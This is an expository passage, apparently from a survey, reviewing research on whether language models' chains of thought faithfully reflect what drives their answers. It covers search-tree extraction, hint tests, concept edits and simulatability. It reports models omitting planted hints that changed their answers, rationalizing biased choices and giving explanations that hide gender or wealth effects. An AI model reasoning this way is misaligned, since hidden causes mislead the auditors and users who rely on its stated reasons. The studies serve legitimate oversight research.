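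Such a tree has little in common with the decision tree fitted to the refund model's answers. A node in a search tree is an option the model wrote about, not a question about the input. Each search tree also describes a single chain, so a second run on the same prompt gives a second tree. A search tree for the £50 coat might have one branch that applies the discounts in turn and another that adds them, but it does not determine which price the model gives. To predict the answer, an investigator has to add a rule for choosing between the branches.

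### Search trees in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules on a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory. The researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games against one another. They analyzed 9,696 chains from the 14 entrants that return their reasoning in full. Most of these are large open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. GPT-OSS-120B counts twice because it played at two levels of reasoning effort.

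GPT-5 read each chain and listed the moves that the model had considered. Suppose a chain says, "If I play (2,4), they can reply at (1,3) or (2,2). Another idea is (0,3)." The numbers give the row and column, and the tree is:

- (2,4)
  - (1,3)
  - (2,2)
- (0,3)

The model's candidate moves are at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and the model's answers to those replies at depth 3. Each edge connects a move to one that follows it. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that appear in the text.

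To check the conversion, a human annotator built trees by hand for 140 chains, ten from each entrant. To calculate the similarity between two trees, the number of edits needed to turn one into the other is divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree, and the result is subtracted from 1. If the handmade tree has ten nodes and GPT-5 misses one, the similarity is 0.9. GPT-5's trees scored 0.956 on average, and 75% were identical to the handmade ones. GPT-5 found 158 moves at depth 3 or below, and the annotator found 164. This is reassuring because missing deep moves would make deep search seem unimportant. However, each chain had only one handmade tree, so the check doesn't show how closely two people would agree.

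The trees were shallow, and the longest line of play in a tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of four to six moves for human players in the same game, but they inferred this from the moves people made, not from written reasoning. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for the number of candidate moves, search depth did not help predict the win rate.

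### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They used a function h that scores a board position from the model's point of view. It counts each side's pairs, threes and fours that could still become a winning line, and adds points for pieces near the centre. They fitted the function's weights to the model's actual moves.

A common way to combine such scores is minimax backup, which assumes that each side makes its best move. The value of a position s is

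V(s) = h(s) if the tree ends at s,

V(s) = the highest value among the next positions if the model moves next,

V(s) = the lowest value among the next positions if the opponent moves next.

Suppose a chain includes moves A and B, which lead to positions scored 2 and 1. It also includes two replies to A, scored −1 and 3, and two replies to B, scored 0 and 2. The opponent would choose the reply that is worst for the model, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. Minimax therefore selects B, although A has the higher score before the opponent replies. The chain leaves out a third legal move, C, which has a score of 3.

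The researchers compared four rules. The full-tree rule applies minimax to the whole tree. The myopic rule uses only the score immediately after each candidate move. The discount rule mixes the two, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on the deeper moves. The no-tree rule scores every legal move without using the chain.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
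| Full-tree | −1 | 0 | not considered | B |
| Discount, γ = 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | not considered | A |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | not considered | A |
| No-tree | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |

A move's probability is proportional to exp(V). The full-tree rule gives B a probability of 73%, and the myopic rule gives A 73%.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 of the 14 entrants that produced enough usable trees to compare. When only one of the two rules predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The discount rule didn't improve on the myopic rule, since its fitted γ was close to zero for every entrant. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the trees, so the list of candidates does contain information about the choice. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted human players'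 moves better than a myopic rule did.

Chen and colleagues tested the fitting procedure on simulated moves, and it identified the rule that generated them for 12 of the 13 entrants. When they repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features, the myopic rule still did better than the full-tree rule, but γ was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and both versions of GPT-OSS-120B. Deeper moves may therefore have some influence on these models.

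The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. The 140 handmade trees contain 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so more than three quarters of the candidates have no reply. The rule scores those candidates before the opponent moves and the others after the opponent replies. If models tend to choose the moves they examine most closely, this difference in scoring lowers the values of the moves they tend to choose. The results are therefore better evidence against minimax than against every use of the deeper moves.

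### Deleting whole branches

The researchers also edited the reasoning chains of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to, the moves it simulated and their depths. On 150 paragraphs annotated by a person, Claude found 98.2% of the simulated moves and gave 97.2% of those the same depth as the annotator. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, closed the reasoning block and had the model choose a move immediately.

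They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Deleting only these paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed for each model when they also deleted text from a branch.

| Text deleted from the branch | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
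| Everything except paragraphs with only depth-1 moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Everything except paragraphs with only depth-1 or only depth-2 moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The first row shows that the models used the text about the chosen move. Deleting one sentence at a time could have missed this, as it did in the coat example. But the models made the same move in 40 to 68% of turns without the branch, since they still had the board and the rest of the chain.

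Restoring the shallow paragraphs was nearly enough to bring back the original choice, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lookahead has a negligible effect. But a paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may also contain a verdict based on the deeper analysis, such as "So (2,4) is strongest". Once that verdict is back in the text, the model can follow it without the analysis. The test therefore can't show whether the deeper moves affected the verdict when the model first wrote it. Resampling the chain from just before the deeper paragraphs would be a better test.

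The move predictions partly address this gap, because they don't depend on which paragraphs remain. If the models had reached their verdicts by minimax, the full-tree rule should have predicted their moves better. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that the models applied minimax to the moves they wrote down.

The paper suggests several reasons for this, which could all be true. A model's attention may be unable to pass values up a tree when the relevant text is spread over a long chain. Models may have learned a different method, such as looking for obvious threats. Or they may be right to ignore deep moves, because their predictions of the board become less reliable with each move. Nothing penalises models for writing lookahead they don't use, either. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only one game, and Chen and colleagues leave open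 whether the findings apply to other tasks. They may not apply to maths problems, for example, where later steps often need the result of an earlier one.

### ReJump and dependency graphs

A search tree shows which options a model considered but not when it returned to them. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records both in two layers. The first is a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each edge links a partial solution to one that builds on it. The second records the order in which the model visited the nodes and labels each jump between them as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack.

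In one example, the task is to write an expression that equals 24 using 3, 11, 11 and 12 once each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1 all found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude went straight to the answer, Grok checked it before giving it, and DeepSeek-R1 tried other expressions and backtracked.

Zeng and colleagues calculate six measures from this structure. One is jump distance, the average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next. Two attempts that differ only in their last step are two edges apart, and two three-step attempts with nothing in common are six edges apart. On this type of puzzle, reasoning models solved more problems than the ordinary models they were built from. A similar share of their individual attempts succeeded, but they made more attempts, and those attempts were more varied.

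Gemini 2.5 Pro converts the chains of thought into trees. On 82 puzzle chains, its trees had a similarity of 0.943 to the correct ones. This test was easy because Gemini had written those chains from the correct trees, and people had then revised the text. Human reviewers judged about 80% of its conversions correct on real chains that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced for competition maths problems.

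A classifier using the six measures correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 92.0% of cases on the maths problems and 79.8% on the puzzles. Always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 69.3% and 67.7%. The maths result is partly circular because by far the most important measure, the share of attempted solutions that were correct, requires knowing the right answer. Most of these chains contain only one or two attempts, so this share is nearly enough to tell whether the final answer is right.

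Jump distance can be measured without knowing the right answer, so it is more useful in practice. When the researchers generated three chains per puzzle and chose the one with the largest jump distance, QwQ-32B solved 82% of puzzles, compared with 76% for a majority vote. Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved from 77% to 84%. Jump distance therefore helps to pick out good chains. The researchers chose among finished chains and did not edit them, so the experiment doesn't show that longer jumps cause correct answers. *Playing Psychic* (2026) similarly predicts correctness on coding tasks from features such as the depth and branching of a tree.

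A tree gives each step only one parent, so it cannot represent a step that combines two earlier results. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead. A small Llama model labels each pair of steps according to whether the later one follows from the earlier one, uses it as background, comments on it, plans or checks the reasoning, or repeats it. A neural network then uses only the graph, not the text, to predict whether the answer is correct. Its predictions were right 64.8 to 70.5% of the time on answers to graduate-level science questions from three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier method based on trees scored 62.9 to 68.2%.

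Banfi and colleagues' network relied most on early planning steps in correct chains. They state that these importance scores explain the network's predictions, not the language model. The scores therefore aren't evidence that early planning made the answers correct, although Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiments also gave planning sentences high importance.

### ReasonOps: a vocabulary of reasoning moves

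*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) describes a chain as a sequence of labelled moves instead of a tree. The researchers collected 44,662 chains from 12 models on eight benchmarks and started a new section at each sentence that begins with one of 5,464 common three-word openings, such as "wait let me". A clustering algorithm then grouped the openings by meaning into seven types, called operators.

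| Operator | Typical opening | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me check" | starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "but the problem" | adds a complication |
| Grounding | "the question is" | refers to given facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer" | draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps" | considers a possibility |
| Backtracking | "wait let me" | signals a possible error |
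| Constraining | "so we need" | states a requirement |

No human annotators checked the labels. Three language models received descriptions of the operators and sorted 350 sections into the seven types. They agreed with the labels 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The label depends only on the opening words, which can be misleading. In the paper's example, a sentence that begins "Therefore" and concludes that the only integer roots are 1 and −2 is labeled as qualifying, not inferring.

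In 79.9% of cases, the operators and opening phrases together identified which of the 12 models had written a chain. Lee and colleagues treat the two Claude models' chains as raw reasoning, but Chen and colleagues list one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, among those that return only summaries. The style of its chains may therefore come partly from whatever produced the summaries.

The sequence of operators also helps predict correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect chain for the same problem, a small network ranked the correct one higher about 70% of the time, or 66% after seeing only the first half of each chain. Ranking the chains by the number of sections that begin with "wait" gave 60%. But the chains for each problem came from all 12 models, and the operators help reveal which model wrote a chain, so some of the network's success may come from recognising the stronger models.

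Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,294 cases of backtracking in answers to science questions. It judged that 85.4% rechecked a single calculation or fact and only 1.6% abandoned the overall approach. A small recheck can still change the answer, as in Du and colleagues' geometry problem.

On easy problems, wrong answers contained relatively more hedging, hypothesizing and backtracking than correct ones. Lee and colleagues say that these moves harm performance on such problems, but the moves may instead result from the model already going wrong. The researchers did not add or remove the moves, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

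### TRUE: carrying out the written steps

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, tests whether another model can reach the answer by following the steps. The first model writes its solution as a list of operations without giving any results. For the coat, the list might be "take 20% off £50, then take 10% off what is left". A verifier, GPT-4o-mini with tools such as a calculator, then tries to carry out the list. Because it doesn't see the original problem, it can't solve it again from scratch, as the models in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests could.

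The main experiment also used GPT-4o-mini to write the steps. When GPT-4o-mini's original answer was right, the verifier reached the right answer 98.1% of the time on school maths, but only 38.5% of the time on questions that require facts from several documents. The prompt used to get the steps also mattered. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and one that asked for a plan first gave similar accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%), but the verifier could reproduce 95.8% of the correct answers from the ordinary prompt and only 45.7% from the planning prompt.

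This check measures whether the steps are complete enough for another model to follow, although Yang presents it as a check of faithfulness. A model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a usable method. It could also use its written steps but leave out a fact the verifier needs.

TRUE also builds a graph from variations on a problem. A language model changes the numbers, names or conditions but keeps the solution method. The steps from all the variants become nodes, with similar steps merged. A node's weight is zero if the step is wrong and otherwise equals the share of variants on which the verifier can carry it out. For example, a correct step that works on four out of five variants has a weight of 0.8.

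The graph is meant to help predict whether the model will solve similar problems. Yang scores these predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better. With the graph, the average fell from 4.63 to 0.85 on maths problems and from 4.90 to 0.97 on general-knowledge questions. The predictions were very poor without the graph, and even with it they were worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.69 if the paper used natural logarithms, as its figures suggest.

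The last part of TRUE does intervene, but on the problems rather than the chains. A language model identifies recurring errors in a group of similar problems, such as overlooking a constraint. The method then adds the conditions for an error to problems the model solved and removes them from problems it got wrong. Shapley values divide the effect on accuracy among the errors. For one group of maths problems, mistakes in calculating areas had the highest value, 0.37. The rankings were not very stable. Even with samples of 40 problems, their average rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so a different sample could easily change which error appears most important.

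## Comparing a model's stated reasons with what moves its answers

The tests on reasoning steps and search trees show whether a chain of thought affects the answer, but not whether something missing from the chain also did. Suppose the shop's model approves a refund partly because the customer claims to be a friend of the manager. Its chain of thought might discuss only the receipt, and those sentences might still influence the decision. To find such omissions, researchers change the prompt in a known way and compare the effect on the answer with the reasons the model gives. They also test whether those reasons help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

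### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question but never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. Barez and colleagues report that biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

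Later studies mostly add a hint that points to one option. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the usual score. The test uses only the questions on which the model chooses the hinted option with the hint but not without it. The score is the share of these questions on which the model names the hint as a reason.

This assumes that the hint caused every change. If a hint changes 20 answers and another five switch to the hinted option by chance, a model that disclosed every real use of the hint would score only 80%.

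In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of completeness. Chua and Evans used a different hint test and found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of hints and prompts.

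*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that it groups as open-weight, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. In these cases, the rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the disclosure rate better than size did. The models disclosed hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, and suggestions they might follow to please someone 53.9% of the time. These rates are approximate because automatic graders differ in what they count as disclosure.

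A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but deliberately leave it out of their answers. The difference could have simpler explanations, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the chain before it, and a keyword search also counts chains that repeat the hint without treating it as a reason.

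Outsiders can rarely get comparable figures for the newest proprietary models, because their developers share only summaries of the reasoning. The test also becomes less informative as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that stronger models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company acknowledges having no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

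Omissions also seem to occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues examined 15 models from the frontier at the time. They conclude that models may favour an answer because of the form of the question and then write a chain that justifies it. For example, a model that tends to answer yes might argue that A is larger than B when asked whether it is, and that B is larger than A when asked the reverse. Such contradictions could also arise because different wordings lead the model to recall different facts. The researchers give several reasons for preferring their explanation, but they did not trace the process inside the models.

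### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They set out four criteria for a faithful chain:

- Causal relevance: each step should make a difference. If an investigator can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, not on another factor that the reasoning covers up.
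- Completeness: the chain should include every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps should meet the standards of good reasoning, such as the rules of logic.

The prompt for the earlier triangle problem might include the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copied the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint would violate dependence and completeness.

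Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about their four criteria. They call them jointly necessary, but also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Their test of relevance can miss steps that duplicate each other, as deletion did in the coat example.

They treat some failures as more serious than others. A chain that rationalises a hinted answer is actively misleading. A chain with a silent correction is still partly useful, as when a model miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. An undisclosed shortcut makes a chain incomplete but not false. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used features that work like a lookup table, but it described the carrying method taught in schools.

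Barez and colleagues also examined how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mention the technique. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain reflecting the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented chains as explanations without relying on them in this way. The papers that did rely on them included 14 of the 35 in medicine, 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, though the last group is too small to compare with the average. The survey shows that researchers commonly assume chains reflect the model's computation, but not that the assumption is wrong in any particular paper.

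Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful because it omits a hint. A model's computation involves many parts working at once, so any short account of it must leave things out. In their view, a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to disclose it at least 80% of the time. In another test of these chains, replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the chains affected the answer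 even though they left out the hint.

#### More samples, more disclosures

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the model would mention the hint eventually. If n of them give the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. This is the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion, the average for gemma-3-4b was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, more samples made little difference for any of the small models.

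Zaman and Srivastava argue that steady growth in faithful@k fits incomplete reporting better than a model that is only occasionally faithful. But faithful@k can't fall as k grows, because each extra response is another chance to find a mention. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be 0.89. With a 0.1% chance, it would be 0.016, which would look flat on a graph. Differences in this chance could therefore produce all of these curves. A user normally reads only one response, so the 13% would matter more to them than the 0.89.

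Detection of mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains that the automatic judge flagged as disclosing the hint actually did so, and the judge found only 31% of the real disclosures. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test and a related one on chains that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

#### Does the chain carry the hint's influence?

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c and cₕ be the chains that the model writes for them, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

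direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old chain. The indirect effect comes from leaving the hint out but inserting the chain the model wrote after seeing it. The following probabilities are invented.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | written without the hint | 0.10 |
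| With the hint | written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | written with the hint | 0.45 |

Here the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three data sets, even though the chains did not disclose the hint. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative.

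An indirect effect shows that the answer depends on the chain, but the chain may still mislead its reader. If a professor's opinion leads the model to invent an argument for option C, and the argument makes C more likely, the indirect effect is large. But the reader doesn't learn that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

Both papers are therefore partly right. A hint test can show that a model omitted something that changed its answer, and Zaman and Srivastava show that the rest of the chain may still affect the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable degree of it a serious risk. Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness and Zaman and Srivastava do not. Under either definition, a chain that omits the professor's opinion would misinform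 an auditor who needs to know whether that opinion affected the answer.

### Changing concepts in the question

A planted hint tests a single cause that the researchers chose. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead test how the information already in a question affects the answer. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

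The full method works as follows:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the others intact.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a data set, which makes the estimates less noisy.
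5. GPT-4o checks how often the explanations imply that each concept was influential.

The causal effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed question and the answers to the original, averaged over the changes. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that treat the concept as influential. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across the question's concepts. The score is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

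In another example, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The question is which of them is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
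|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined". GPT-4o's explanations cited the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid a judgment when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

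The scores are less informative than the effects behind them. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though it almost never cites wealth, which has an effect of 0.28. Claude's three effects are all 0.03, which leaves almost no variation for a correlation to measure. Its score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) must come largely from the statistical model, which uses information from other questions.

Matton and colleagues tested 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams. On the social questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The medical scores were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50. One medical question described a cheerleader with signs of an eating disorder who arrived at hospital alert and oriented. Of the concepts the paper reports for this question, her mental state had the largest effect on Claude's choice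 of treatment, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects.

The method finds causes that researchers did not insert themselves, but it relies on GPT-4o to change one concept without changing anything else. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when concepts are correlated. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader objection to such tests that language models can react to changes in spacing or punctuation. Part of a measured effect may therefore come from the new wording. Rewriting the questions without changing any concept would show how large that part is.

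### Contradicting the explanation

Sometimes the stated reason is not in the question, so it cannot be tested by changing or removing part of the question. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, therefore add a statement that contradicts the explanation and check whether the answer changes. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the researchers add a statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers yes.

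If X is the question, E the explanation and ¬E its contradiction, the score is

S = f(X) − f(X, ¬E),

where f is the model's output for its original answer, such as a probability. The method then tries to improve the explanation. It shows a language model the earlier explanations with their scores and asks for one that scores higher, until the contradiction reverses the answer or the method reaches a set number of attempts. The model that writes the explanations need not be the one that gave the answer.

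The magnet example also shows the weakness of this test. A model that accepts the false statement will answer yes, whether it originally reasoned about poles or recalled the answer to a familiar question. The score measures how strongly a new claim affects the model's answer, and repeated revision favours explanations whose denial has a large effect.

An incomplete explanation can also score high. Suppose the refund model treats the statement "there is no receipt" exactly like a missing receipt. For a complete request, the explanation "approved because there is a receipt" then scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Contradicting it reverses the more likely answer, so the search would stop there, before adding the date to the explanation. The test does reject "approved because the wording is polite", which scores zero.

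Chuang and colleagues report that their method's explanations score higher than those from strong baselines and agree more closely with human explanations. The higher scores are expected because the method maximises the score, while the closer agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the refund model refuses a request and explains that the purchase date is missing, an observer can predict that it would approve the same request with a recent date. The test has four steps:

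1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation available.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the first model actually gives.

Simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Since there is less room for improvement when the predictor is already accurate, Mayne and colleagues also calculate

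normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 percentage points and the normalised gain is 33%, because the error rate falls by a third, from 30% to 20%.

They tested 18 models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven data sets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%).

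Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car will hit four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, which that principle cannot explain.

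Some errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary when sampled repeatedly. Given this variation, a perfect explanation could have given Qwen3-32B a normalised gain of at most 77.8%. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

#### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

An explanation might help only because it contains useful reasoning about the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains.

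| Model family | With its own explanations | With explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the borrowed explanations, written without access to the model they were supposed to explain, achieved 88 to 95% of the gain. The rest of the gain may not require introspection either. A model's justifications draw on the same learned associations that shape its other answers, so they can reflect its general tendencies even if they don't describe how it reached a particular answer.

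#### Human observers

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

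Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could distract. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers.

In the same study, the explanations helped language models much more, raising a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the automatic predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This makes it doubtful that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured would carry over to human readers.

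#### Attribution scores in words

Researchers can also use simulatability to compare a model's stated reasons with the attribution scores described earlier. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues to find the most influential parts of a passage and put them into words, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They studied three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same encyclopedia passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

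| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most, and a quoted sentence helped far more than a justification the model wrote after answering. Fluent wording made little difference. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, chains of thought had no clear advantage over these later justifications, so the ranking seems to depend on the task.

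Much of the advantage came from information about the passage. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That fact nearly answers the question for any model that reads the passage carefully, so it reveals little about how Llama in particular reached its answer.

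#### Good predictions with a missing cause

An explanation can greatly improve an observer's predictions of a model's answers while omitting a cause. In the earlier set of 100 refund requests, receipts and recent dates nearly always came together. Suppose an observer sees that the model approved a complete request. Without an explanation, the observer might expect approval every time, which would match the model's likelier answer on 48 requests. If the stated reason for the approval is that there was a receipt, an observer who applies this rule is right on 98 requests, a normalised gain of 96%, although the explanation leaves out the date.

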